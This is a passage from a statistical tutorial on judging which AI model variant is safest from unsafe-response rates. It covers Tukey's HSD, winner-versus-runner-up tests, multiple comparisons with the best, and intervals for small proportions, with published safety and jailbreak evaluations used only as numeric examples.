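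A significant F test doesn't guarantee that Tukey's HSD will find a significant difference between any two models. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, scored each model in ten areas, such as misinformation and privacy. The average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2% safe responses. The F test was significant (p = 0.04), but Tukey's HSD found no significant difference between any two models. The published averages and standard deviations give a pooled standard error of 7.97 points, so q = 33.8/7.97 = 4.24. The critical value for 20 models and 180 degrees of freedom is about 5.09, which makes the HSD about 41 points, larger than the 33.8-point gap between the highest and lowest averages.

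Contreras attributes the result to the small sample of ten scores per model. Another reason is that some areas were much harder than others for all the models. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The analysis counted these differences between areas as noise, although every model was tested on the same ten areas.

Tukey's method doesn't require a significant F test first, though this requirement is common and Mandujano Reyes recommends it. The critical q already limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, so a preliminary F test can only remove findings. If A had given 61 unsafe answers, the developer would have lost the one real finding in the data by requiring a significant F. OnlineStatBook states that there is no logical or statistical reason to run an analysis of variance first, and Gurvich and Naumova quote Jason Hsu, who called the habit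 "an unfortunate common practice".

A related procedure, the Hayter–Fisher test, does require a significant F first. It compensates by using the smaller critical value for k − 1 variants, according to MRC CBU's *More on the Hayter-Fisher multiple comparison test*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit. For a set of eight, the critical value is 4.17 instead of 4.29, which would lower the required gap from 6.9 to 6.7 points. A developer who insists on a preliminary F test should at least use the Hayter–Fisher test, because the smaller critical value slightly increases power.

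### Seven models under adversarial prompts

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave seven open-weight models the same 250 adversarial prompts. A judge model decided whether each response contained harmful content, in full or in part. Fourteen of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly, but Niloy and Rahaman did not correct for multiple comparisons because they regarded the study as exploratory.

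The published rates are enough to apply the range criterion. The pooled standard error is 2.73 points and the critical value for seven models is 4.17, so the honestly significant difference (HSD) is 11.4 points. Nine pairs of models differ by more than this.

| Model | Unsafe-response rate (%) | Significantly safer than | Safer only without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B |
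| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0 | Mistral-7B | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | Mistral-7B | none |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | Mistral-7B | none |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | none | none |

Mistral-7B is clearly the least safe and is in six of the nine pairs. The test cannot distinguish between the four models with the lowest rates. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections give the same nine pairs.

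This calculation makes assumptions that the study does not meet. The models' scores are not independent, because every model answered the same prompts. A paired analysis would probably be more sensitive and might recover some of the five lost pairs. The prompts are also not a simple random sample, because they came in five groups of 50 with very different rates.

The variances are also unequal, ranging from 0.14 for Llama-3-8B to 0.24 for Mistral-7B. The Games–Howell method allows for this. It still uses the studentized range, but it replaces the pooled variance with the two variants' own variances and calculates separate degrees of freedom for each pair, as the software company Minitab explains in *Methods and formulas for multiple comparisons in One-Way ANOVA*. The method gives the same nine pairs here.

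The judge is a bigger concern because Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and the model with the lowest rate changed when they scored the responses in other ways. Llama-3-8B has the lowest rate if partly harmful responses count, Llama-3.1-8B if only fully harmful ones do, and Phi-4-14B under a simple rule based on refusal phrases. Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot determine which of these measures is right.

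### Nine models on a knowledge test

The second published comparison has far more data. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for comparing model evaluations and applies it to nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs with Holm's correction, reasoning that a ranking implies a comparison of every pair. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first place and GPT-4o in second.

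The range criterion gives the same result. The pooled standard error is 0.32 points and the critical value for nine models is 4.39, so the honestly significant difference (HSD) is their product, 1.4 points. The three non-significant gaps are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the smallest significant one is 1.5. All eight gaps would have been significant under an ordinary test.

Chandrahas reports the same Holm p-value, 0.065, for all three gaps. The other 33 pairs pass easily, so Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the three remaining p-values by three. An adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it, so the other two are raised to the same value.

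The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed each model's total of right and wrong answers from its published accuracy and treated the nine sets as independent, though all the models answered the same questions. Chandrahas expects that the hard questions were hard for all of them. If so, a paired test would be more sensitive and would probably find at most three non-significant neighbours.

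## Does a significant gap between best and worst show that one variant beats all the others?

No, a significant range shows that the true rates are not all equal, and one bad variant is enough to cause that. In the eight-variant example, the 7.8-point gap between A and H was significant. Without H, q for the other seven falls from 4.82 to 3.1, well below the critical value of 4.17. The evidence of a difference therefore came mainly from H being unsafe.

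The claim that A is the safest variant depends on its 2.0-point lead over the runner-up, B. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.617, or 2.29 points, so z is 0.87 and the p-value is 0.38.

Niloy and Rahaman's seven models show the same pattern more strongly. Their q is 16.4, four times the critical value, because Mistral-7B gave so many unsafe answers. But the two safest models gave 43 and 46 unsafe answers out of 250, a difference with a p-value of about 0.8. Testing every pair doesn't necessarily identify a winner either. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) gives "Algorithm A is better than C, and B is better than E" as a typical result.

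### Testing the winner against the runner-up

Gutmann and Maymin proved that the developer needs to test only the winner against the runner-up if the scores are independent and normal with equal variance. The test is the ordinary two-sided one, with no correction for the number of variants. If the difference is significant at the 5% level, the developer can say that the winner is safer than every other variant. In the example, this requires a lead of 4.5 points, and the required lead would be the same with a hundred variants.

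The same ordinary test fails badly on the two extreme variants but not on the top two, because extra variants widen the range but shrink the winner's lead over the runner-up. Among equally safe variants, that lead averages 1.13 standard errors when there are two variants, 0.85 when there are three and 0.57 when there are eight. The chance that it reaches the threshold of 2.77 standard errors is 5% with two variants, 1.4% with three and 0.14% with eight.

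A false claim is most likely when two variants tie for the lowest true rate and the rest have much higher rates. The others then have no chance of getting a measured rate between those two, so the test has the same 5% error rate as it would with only two variants. Gutmann and Maymin showed that no other arrangement of true rates gives a higher error rate, and that this still holds when the developer estimates the common variance.

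Calibrating this test by simulating eight equally safe variants, as one does for the range, would overstate the evidence that A is the safest. In that simulation, the best variant leads by 2.0 points or more only 10% of the time, so A's lead would get a p-value of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.38. The 5% threshold would be a lead of about 2.5 points. If two variants were tied for safest and the other six were far behind, a developer who used that threshold would falsely declare a winner 27% of the time.

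### Why no correction is needed

*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) extended the result to several kinds of count, including independent binomial counts such as the number of unsafe answers out of 500. The ordinary test for binomial counts is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of unsafe answers from two variants as given and calculates how often equally safe variants would split that total at least as unevenly. A gave 60 unsafe answers and B gave 70, so the p-value is 0.40.

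The argument has five steps:

1. **Turn the claim into pairs.** A fails to be the safest if at least one rival has a true rate as low as A's or lower. The developer therefore has to rule out every rival, and can do so by using the largest of the seven p-values. If some rival really is as safe as A, that rival's own p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and the largest p-value can't be smaller.
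2. **Allow for the selection.** The developer tests A only because A won, so each p-value should count only outcomes in which A wins. Suppose A and B are equally safe, and hold fixed their combined total and all the other counts. Every split of the total is then as likely as its mirror image, and A is ahead in half of them.
3. **Double the p-value.** Leaving out the half in which A is behind doubles the one-sided p-value against B. The result is the ordinary two-sided p-value.
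4. **Find the largest p-value.** Hung and Fithian prove that it is always the one for the runner-up. The proof relies on a property called Schur-concavity. Roughly, it means that when all the variants are equally safe, an even spread of counts is at least as likely as an uneven one with the same total.
5. **Add up the errors.** Only one variant wins each evaluation. If a variant that is not the best wins, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. The chances of winning add up to one, so the overall error rate is also at most 5%.

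Hung and Fithian illustrate the method with a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, treated as a simple random sample. Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz had 214, and 11 other options had fewer. If Trump and Cruz were tied, their 490 votes would split like 490 tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.006 (the p-value). This is enough to conclude that Trump led every other option, even though nobody had chosen the two names in advance.

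The same paper gives an example of researchers choosing the wrong comparison. A study asked 20 children which of seven values they most hoped to embody, and eight chose fame. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.006 from testing whether fame's share was above one seventh. Comparing fame with the runner-up, benevolence, which five children chose, gives a p-value of 0.58.

The test can also give a lower bound on the winner's lead. If scores are normal with equal variance, the lower end of the ordinary 95% interval for the winner's lead over the runner-up also holds for its lead over every other variant. If A's observed rate had been 6.0 points below B's, the developer could say that A's true rate was at least 1.5 points below every other variant's.

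If the winner passes, the developer can compare the runner-up with the variant in third place, then third with fourth, and so on, stopping at the first non-significant result. Hung and Fithian prove that this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. In the poll, the procedure verifies the first four places. If the MMLU scores of Chandrahas's nine models were independent, it would also verify their complete order, including the three gaps that Holm's correction left unresolved.

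The disadvantage is that the procedure ends if two variants near the top are too close to separate. It would stop at the first step for Niloy and Rahaman's models, so the developer could not even conclude that Mistral-7B was less safe than the others, a conclusion that Tukey's method allows.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) corrects Hung and Fithian's suggestion that with k variants one could raise the 5% level to 5% × k/(k − 1), or 5.7% for eight, because the best variant will sometimes win. That level is too lenient for the claim that the winner is strictly safer than the rest. When two variants tie for the lowest true rate, neither is strictly the safest, so any claim of a winner is false and testing at the 5% level already gives a 5% error rate. The higher level is valid for the weaker claim that the winner is at least as safe as every other variant. With only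 two variants, that claim needs only a one-sided test at 5%.

Sood also shows that when counts can tie, the error rate among evaluations won by a particular variant can exceed its limit, and gives a corrected p-value. The example uses three variants with only four trials each. With 500 prompts, a tie for first place is much less likely, so the correction should matter little.

### When some scores are noisier than others

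*Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) shows that the simple test can fail when normal scores have unequal variances. In its example, higher scores are better, and four of the five candidates have precise scores. The fifth has a very noisy score but the highest true mean by a small margin. If the fifth happens to score below two of the others, those two become the winner and runner-up. Their scores are precise enough for the test to give a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, although neither is the best candidate.

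In this setting the error rate is at least 34.4% instead of 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues calculated this with the one-sided threshold of 1.645, so the two-sided test's error rate may be slightly lower.

Their remedy is to compare the winner with every rival and use the largest p-value, as in the first step of Hung and Fithian's argument. When lower is better, let the winner have observed rate x₁ and standard error σ₁, and let rival j have xⱼ and σⱼ. The p-value against rival j is

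pⱼ = Φ((x₁ − xⱼ)/√(σ₁² + σⱼ²)) / Φ((γⱼ − mⱼ)/τⱼ)

where

- mⱼ = (σⱼ²x₁ + σ₁²xⱼ)/(σ₁² + σⱼ²), an average of the two rates that gives more weight to the more precise one
- τⱼ = σ₁²/√(σ₁² + σⱼ²)
- γⱼ is either mⱼ or the lowest rate among the remaining variants, whichever is smaller.

The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value. The denominator is the chance that the winner would have won if it were exactly as safe as rival j, given the other scores. For the runner-up, that chance is always one half, so the ratio is the ordinary two-sided p-value. In the five-candidate example, the largest p-value is 0.42, from the comparison with the noisy candidate.

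Developers can run into this problem if they test some variants on far fewer prompts than others. Suppose the winner has a rate of 8% and the runner-up 12%, each on 2,000 prompts, and a third variant has 14% on only 50 prompts. The p-value for the winner against the runner-up is about 0.00002, but against the third variant it is 0.22. The third variant could easily be the safest, so the developer would have to test it on more prompts before claiming that the winner is.

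If every variant answers the same number of prompts, unequal variances in yes-or-no scores are not a problem. A score's variance then depends only on the true rate, so two equally safe variants also have equal variances, and Hung and Fithian's result for binomial counts applies. In the eight-variant example, the corrected test with each variant's own standard error gives a p-value of 0.35, and B still has the largest p-value. Goldwasser and colleagues leave correlated scores, such as those from shared prompts, to future work.

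They also give a real example in which lower is better. In a US health survey, college graduates reported an average of 3.13 days of bad mental health a month, compared with 4.20 for the next-lowest of five education groups. The test verified that college graduates had the lowest true average (p = 0.002).

### Which variants could still be the best

If A's lead over B is not significant, the developer still has to choose a variant. Jason Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) can be used to find which variants could be the best and how much safety might be lost by choosing A. For each variant, MCB gives an interval for the variant's true rate minus the lowest true rate among the others. A negative difference means the variant is the best, and a positive difference is how far it is behind the best.

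Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, wrote the method for the case in which higher is better. When lower is better, the interval for variant i has these ends:

- **Lower end:** x̄ᵢ − (lowest observed rate among the others) − M, or zero if that is smaller.
- **Upper end:** x̄ᵢ − (lowest observed rate among the others) + M, or zero if that is larger.

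The margin M is d × s × √(2/n), where d is a critical value. For eight variants and many prompts, d is 2.34, so M is 2.34 × 2.29, or 5.4 points.

| Variant | Observed rate (%) | Rate minus lowest other rate (points) | MCB interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | −2.0 | −7.4 to 3.4 |
| B | 14.0 | 2.0 | −3.4 to 7.4 |
| C | 14.4 | 2.4 | −3.0 to 7.8 |
| D | 15.0 | 3.0 | −2.4 to 8.4 |
| E | 15.6 | 3.6 | −1.8 to 9.0 |
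| F | 16.2 | 4.2 | −1.2 to 9.6 |
| G | 17.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 to 10.4 |
| H | 19.8 | 7.8 | 0 to 13.2 |

An interval that starts at zero rules a variant out as the single safest, so the developer can eliminate H but none of the others. The upper end of A's interval means A is at most 3.4 points less safe than the best of the others. The developer can't call A the safest, but might reasonably release it if a 3.4-point loss is tolerable.

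If A had led B by more than 5.4 points, A's interval would have ended at zero and all the others would have started at zero. The developer could then have said that A was at least as safe as every other variant.

#### Where the margin comes from

Horrace and Schmidt (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons with the Best, with Economic Applications*, explain that the proof builds on existing methods for comparing several treatments with a control, such as the current drug. MCB treats the unknown best variant as the control.

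Let b be the best variant, and let e be the error in a variant's observed rate. The margin M is large enough that, with 95% probability,

e_b − eⱼ ≤ M for every other variant j.

Whenever this is true, all eight intervals are correct. The true rate of b is no higher than any other variant's, so its observed rate can exceed another variant's by at most M. The same inequality limits how far each other variant's true rate can be above b's. Because one set of inequalities covers both ends of the intervals, the critical value is one-sided.

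To find the margin, measure errors in standard errors of a single rate and let c = √2 × d. If the error of the best variant is −z, each of the others must have an error above −z − c, which has probability Φ(z + c). There are k − 1 others, so c is the solution of

∫ φ(z) Φ(z + c)^(k−1) dz = 0.95

This integral treats σ as known, which is accurate enough with thousands of degrees of freedom. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) gives a more general version that allows for an estimated σ and unequal standard errors. In Python, the simple version is:

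```python
from scipy.integrate import quad
from scipy.optimize import brentq
from scipy.stats import norm
def mcb_lead(k):
    cover = lambda c: quad(
        lambda z: norm.pdf(z) * norm.cdf(z + c)**(k - 1), -8, 8)[0]
    return brentq(lambda c: cover(c) - 0.95, 0, 10)
print(mcb_lead(8))
```

The result is 3.31. Multiplying it by the pooled standard error of 1.617 gives the margin of 5.4 points.

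d is also Charles Dunnett's critical value for one-sided comparisons with a control. According to *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (2026), statisticians who could not yet compute the joint probability used a product of separate probabilities instead. For seven comparisons, that shortcut gives 2.44 instead of 2.34, which is slightly too strict.

#### Subset selection

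Shanti Gupta developed a simpler method in the 1950s and 1960s that returns a list of variants containing the best one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. Gupta and Miescke, in *Optimality of Subset Selection Procedures for Ranking Means of Three Normal Populations*, describe the aim as keeping the list as short as possible on average. For normal scores with equal variance, the developer keeps every variant whose observed rate is within M of the winner's. In the example, the cutoff is 17.4%, so the developer keeps A to G.

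MCB gives the same list at the same confidence level, because it keeps the variants whose intervals extend below zero. Hsu showed that MCB also covers indifference-zone selection, an older approach that helps in planning an evaluation. The developer first decides how large a difference matters, then uses enough prompts to make M equal to that difference. If the best variant's true lead is at least that large, it will come out best in the evaluation with at least 95% probability. With 500 prompts per variant, this guarantee holds for true leads of 5.4 points or more. Extending it to leads of 2 points would take about 3,600 prompts per variant.

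Subset selection can serve as a test of the winner, because a list with only one variant on it identifies the best. Painsky notes that a test of the winner can't, in general, produce the list. But the list can be a weak way to verify a winner. Hung and Fithian considered a poll of 50 people in which one candidate had 30% support and nine others shared the rest equally. Their test verified the leader about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the standard subset method. That method used a fixed threshold that had to allow for two candidates with half the votes each, while their test adjusted to the votes the top two received.

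MCB statements can also be correct more often than their stated confidence level. Horrace and Schmidt found in simulations that 90% MCB statements were often correct more than 99% of the time. They used two-sided critical values, which give wider intervals than Hsu's version.

Researchers are still developing these methods for machine learning. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) studies lists meant to include the model with the lowest expected loss, allowing for ties. Painsky compares algorithms over many datasets and defines the best as the one most likely to win on a new dataset. If the leader won on 40 of 100 datasets, Painsky's large-sample formula would keep every algorithm with at least 21 wins on the list. The algorithm most likely to win may not have the best average score, so a developer should choose a definition of "best" before looking at the results.

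### How large a lead each method requires

MCB needs a correction for the number of variants, but the test of winner against runner-up does not. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (de Heide, 2026) explains where the correction comes from. The claim that variant b is the best combines k − 1 statements, one for each rival, and b is eliminated if even one rival looks much better. The true best variant can therefore be wrongly eliminated in k − 1 ways, and the margin has to cover them all. To confirm the winner, however, a developer has to show that it beats every rival, and extra rivals only make that harder.

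Tukey's method accounts for possible errors in every pair of variants, so it needs the largest correction. Minitab recommends MCB over Tukey's method because MCB makes fewer comparisons and therefore gives narrower intervals at the same family-wise error rate. The table gives the lead each method requires, in standard errors of a single rate, assuming many prompts per variant.

| Variants (k) | Winner against runner-up | MCB | Tukey |
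|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 3.06 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 2.77 | 3.31 | 4.29 |
| 20 | 2.77 | 3.72 | 5.01 |

With two variants, MCB requires a smaller lead than the test of winner against runner-up, because MCB shows only that the winner is at least as safe as the other variant, while the test shows that it is strictly safer. With four or more variants, MCB requires a larger lead than the test.

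The table below gives the requirements for the eight variants in the example. Its third column shows the number of prompts per variant at which a lead of 2.0 points would be enough.

| Method | Required lead (points) | Prompts needed for a 2.0-point lead | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner against runner-up | 4.5 | 2,500 | The winner is safer than every other variant |
| MCB | 5.4 | 3,600 | The winner is at least as safe as every other variant, and each variant has limits on its distance from the best of the others |
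| Tukey | 6.9 | 6,000 | The winner is safer than every other variant, and every pair has limits on its difference |

With 500 prompts, the winner needs at least 23 fewer unsafe answers than the runner-up to be called the safest under the simple test, 27 fewer under MCB and 35 fewer under Tukey's method. A had only 10 fewer than B, so the developer can't call A the safest under any of the three.

The stricter methods are worth using if the developer needs the additional claims they support. A developer who only wants to announce a winner can use the simple test, as long as the comparison includes the true runner-up, even if that is a variant the developer would not have published. MCB is more useful to a developer who has to choose a variant whatever the result, because it still gives a shortlist and a limit on the possible loss when no variant is clearly ahead. Tukey's method is useful for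 questions that don't involve the best variant, such as whether G is safer than H.

The developer should choose the method before seeing the scores. If A had led B by 5.0 points, the developer would have declared A the safest using the simple test but kept B on the shortlist using MCB. Both results would be valid, but each method has its own 5% chance of error, so a developer who uses both and reports the more favourable result could be wrong more than 5% of the time.

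## What goes wrong when the scores are rates of unsafe answers?

Tukey's method and MCB use one pooled standard error for every variant, which assumes all the variants' scores have the same variance. Rates of unsafe answers break that assumption. An unsafe answer scores 1 with probability p and a safe answer scores 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average score is p. Unsafe answers are therefore 1 − p above the average, and safe answers are p below it. The variance is the average squared distance, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to the p(1 − p) used earlier. Two variants with different true rates therefore have different variances, unless their rates add up to 100%.

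The table shows what this means for a benchmark of 500 prompts. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for the normal curve and positive when the right-hand tail is longer.

| True rate | Expected unsafe answers | Variance of one score | Standard error (points) | Skewness of the observed rate | Chance that the usual 95% interval lies wholly below the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
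| 0.2% | 1 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.010 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 12% |
| 3% | 15 | 0.029 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 7% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.090 | 1.34 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 20% | 100 | 0.160 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 50% | 250 | 0.250 | 2.24 | 0 | 3% |

The variance grows sixteenfold as the rate of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 20%, but only by about half from 20% to 50%. Pooling the variances did little harm in the earlier example of eight variants, whose rates ran from 12.0% to 19.8%. Using separate variances for the safest and least safe variants would raise the required gap only from 6.9 to 7.0 points. Pooling is much riskier when the best variants fail on 1% of prompts and the worst on 20%.

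Published error bars show the same pattern. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), eight attacker models wrote questions meant to trick Llama-3.1-70B into unfaithful answers. Each attacker made 1,500 attempts. The weakest succeeded 1.67% of the time (95% interval 1.13% to 2.45%) and the strongest 13.00% (95% interval 11.39% to 14.80%). The strongest attacker's interval is 2.6 times as wide as the weakest's.

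This problem has little effect on the test of whether all the variants are equal, because equal true rates imply equal variances. It matters more for claims about particular pairs, because Tukey's guarantee for pairs requires all the observed rates to have errors of the same typical size, even when the true rates differ.

### Rates near zero

The last column of the table is for the Wald interval, the one most people learn first, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It should lie wholly below the true rate 2.5% of the time, but for a variant with a true rate of 1% this happens in 12% of evaluations, because the standard error is calculated from the observed rate. When a variant gives only two unsafe answers by chance, its observed rate and standard error are both too low, so the interval is too low and too narrow. This is worse for a safety claim than an interval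 that is too high, because it makes the variant look safer than it is.

When a variant gives no unsafe answers, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Resampling the answers, as in the bootstrap, doesn't help, because resampling 500 safe answers produces only safe answers. Yet a variant with a true rate of p gives 500 safe answers with probability (1 − p)^500, which is still 5% when p is 0.6%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. For n prompts the limit is roughly 3/n, the "rule of three", because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

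Finding no unsafe answers is also weak evidence for choosing between two very safe variants. Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts, the chance of this result is 59% if the true rate is 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%, so it barely shifts the odds between the two rates. But if the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to make the chance of finding no unsafe answers less than 5%.

The 0.6% limit applies to a variant that the developer chose in advance. If ten variants all have a true rate of 0.5%, there is a 57% chance that at least one gives no unsafe answers to 500 prompts. A limit that holds for all ten at once, and so for whichever one scores best, is about 1.05%.

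For a single rate, the usual remedy is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For zero unsafe answers in 500, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.76%. Its upper end is above 0.6% because the interval is approximate and two-sided. At a true rate of 1% with 500 prompts, it contains the true rate 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the Wald interval. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports them for safety rates on five sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues.

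However, separate intervals aren't enough to tell whether one variant is safer than another. If two variants give 5 and 15 unsafe answers out of 500 each, their Wilson intervals run from 0.4% to 2.3% and from 1.8% to 4.9%. These intervals overlap, but the difference is significant when tested directly.

### When pooling hides a real lead

Suppose those two are the winner and runner-up among eight variants, and the other six each give 100 unsafe answers. The rates are 1%, 3% and 20%, so the variances of a single score are 0.0099, 0.0291 and 0.16. The average variance over the eight variants is 0.125, and 96% of it comes from the other six. The pooled standard error of a rate is 1.58 points, so the HSD is 4.29 × 1.58, or 6.8 points. The winner's lead of 2.0 points is far smaller than the HSD.

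The standard error of the difference between the top two variants is 0.88 points when calculated from their own variances, but 2.24 points when calculated from the pooled variance. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the two variants' own counts and is a valid test of the winner here, gives a p-value of 0.039. The developer can therefore say that the winner is safer than every other variant, although Tukey's method would not have detected this difference. MCB would also have kept the runner-up on the shortlist, because its margin would be 5.2 points.

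The pooled interval for the runner-up's rate minus the winner's runs from −4.8 to 8.8 percentage points. For the lower end to be true, the winner's true rate would have to be at least 4.8%. A variant with a 4.8% rate would give five or fewer unsafe answers in 500 about twice in a million evaluations.

A developer could make the winner's lead look even less impressive by adding more bad checkpoints to the comparison. The extra checkpoints would raise the pooled variance and the critical value, though they don't affect which of the two leading variants is safer.

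### When pooling creates a false difference

The opposite happens when most of the variants are safe. Suppose six variants each give 10 unsafe answers in 500, a rate of 2%, and the other two give 100 and 125, or 20% and 25%. The six safe variants lower the pooled standard error to 1.08 points and the HSD to 4.6 points, so the 5.0-point gap between the two worst variants counts as significant under Tukey's method.

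The standard error of the difference between those two variants, calculated from their own variances, is 2.6 points. An ordinary two-sample test, with no correction for multiple comparisons, gives a p-value of 0.058, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.07. The studentized range test is more lenient here than the ordinary test, although it is designed to be stricter.

If the two worst variants had the same true rate of 22.5%, Tukey's method would falsely separate them about 8% of the time, which exceeds the 5% allowed for all 28 pairs together. With 18 variants at 1% and two at 30%, it would falsely separate the worst two about 18% of the time. This error matters less for choosing the safest variant, since the developer would release neither of the two. But it could mislead a developer who wants to know which of two training changes did more damage.

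### What simulations of the test found

Older simulations look more reassuring. Ramseyer and Tcheng (1972), in *The Robustness of the Studentized Range Statistic*, used simulated data to study how non-normal scores and unequal variances affect the Type I error rate of q. Keselman and Toothaker (1974), in *Comparison of Tukey's T-Method and Scheffé's S-Method*, did a similar study of Tukey's method. For each condition, they simulated four groups with equal true means 1,000 times and counted how often the method found a difference.

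When Keselman and Toothaker gave each group 11 normally distributed scores, with variances of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the method gave a false positive in 5.2% of runs, close to the intended 5%. They then gave the groups 8, 9, 11 and 16 scores. The error rate fell below 5% when the larger groups had the larger variances, but rose well above 5% when the smaller groups did, because the pooled variance gives most weight to the larger groups, which then had the least noise. A developer who tests obviously unsafe variants on fewer prompts to save money would raise the error rate in the same way. Sample sizes do vary in practice. In *ShallowDefend*, one result is based on 300 dialogues and the others on 537.

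The 5.2% figure does not apply to the two-worst-variants example. Keselman and Toothaker's simulated groups had equal means but unequal variances, which can't happen with yes-or-no scores. For rates, the dangerous case is when some variants have equal rates and others have very different ones. The variances can also differ by much more than the simulation's fourfold ratio.

Keselman and Toothaker's results on skewness are more relevant. They repeated the study with scores from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same mean and variance as the normal scores. An average of 11 such scores has a skewness of about 0.5. The unsafe-response rate measured on 500 prompts has a similar skewness, 0.44, when the true rate is 1%. Error rates were generally lower than with normal scores, but about the same when the smaller groups had the larger variances.

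A direct calculation for rates is consistent with this. If eight variants all have a true rate of 1% and the variance is known, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates exceeds the 5% critical value in 5.0% of evaluations. Skewness affects a comparison less than a single rate because the difference between two equally skewed errors is symmetric. When rates are near zero, the test of whether any variants differ is therefore more reliable than the intervals that developers print beside each rate.

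### Intervals designed for proportions

Biostatisticians faced the same combination of yes-or-no outcomes and many groups, for example when comparing the share of animals that develop tumours at several doses. In *Multiple comparisons for analyzing dichotomous response*, Piegorsch (1991) simulated simultaneous confidence intervals for differences between proportions. With the usual variance estimates, the intervals all contained the true differences less often than intended unless the groups had more than about 300 observations in total. For smaller samples, Piegorsch recommended a different construction, based on work by Beal.

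A sample large enough to compare unsafe-answer rates near 30% may be too small for rates near 1%. Testing eight variants on 500 prompts each gives 4,000 observations, but at a rate of 1% each variant produces only about five unsafe answers. According to *Multiple comparisons of k binomial proportions* (2013), the Wald intervals that Piegorsch combined with the studentized range performed poorly when the true proportions were small, and so did Bonferroni intervals.

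The same paper describes a simple repair that Agresti and colleagues published in 2008. Before calculating anything, the analyst adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. The interval for each pair then uses the two groups' own adjusted variances together with the critical value of the studentized range:

(p̃ᵢ − p̃ⱼ) ± (q*/√2) × √[p̃ᵢ(1 − p̃ᵢ)/(nᵢ + 2) + p̃ⱼ(1 − p̃ⱼ)/(nⱼ + 2)]

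Here p̃ᵢ is the adjusted rate, (unsafe answers + 1)/(nᵢ + 2). Dividing q* by √2 converts it to the scale of a t statistic.

For the winner and runner-up with 5 and 15 unsafe answers, the adjusted rates are 6/502 and 16/502, or 1.2% and 3.2%. The interval for their difference runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, compared with −4.8 to 8.8 under pooling. The lead was significant under Fisher's test, but this interval still includes zero because it is one of 28 simultaneous intervals.

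The imaginary answers matter most when neither variant gave any unsafe answers. The Wald interval for their difference then runs from zero to zero, as if the developer had proved the variants identical, while the adjusted interval extends 0.85 points on each side of zero. The adjustment pulls every rate towards 50%, so a developer should use it only to calculate intervals and should still publish the raw rates.

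The R function `binomRDci` computes similar simultaneous intervals, but uses a multivariate normal calculation instead of the studentized range. It offers the plain Wald interval and two adjusted versions. R Documentation's *Simultaneous confidence intervals for contrasts of independent binomial proportions* warns that all the function's methods are approximate, and that with small samples and extreme rates the true confidence level may be far from the stated one.

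### The Games–Howell method

The Games–Howell method, applied earlier to Niloy and Rahaman's seven models, gives each pair of variants its own standard error. It works for any kind of score. Variants i and j differ significantly if

|x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ| > q* × √[½(sᵢ²/nᵢ + sⱼ²/nⱼ)]

where sᵢ² is the variance within variant i alone. With aᵢ = sᵢ²/nᵢ, the degrees of freedom for q* are

ν = (aᵢ + aⱼ)² / [aᵢ²/(nᵢ − 1) + aⱼ²/(nⱼ − 1)]

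If one variant is much noisier than the other, ν is close to that variant's own degrees of freedom, because its variance estimate accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

The table applies the method to the two examples.

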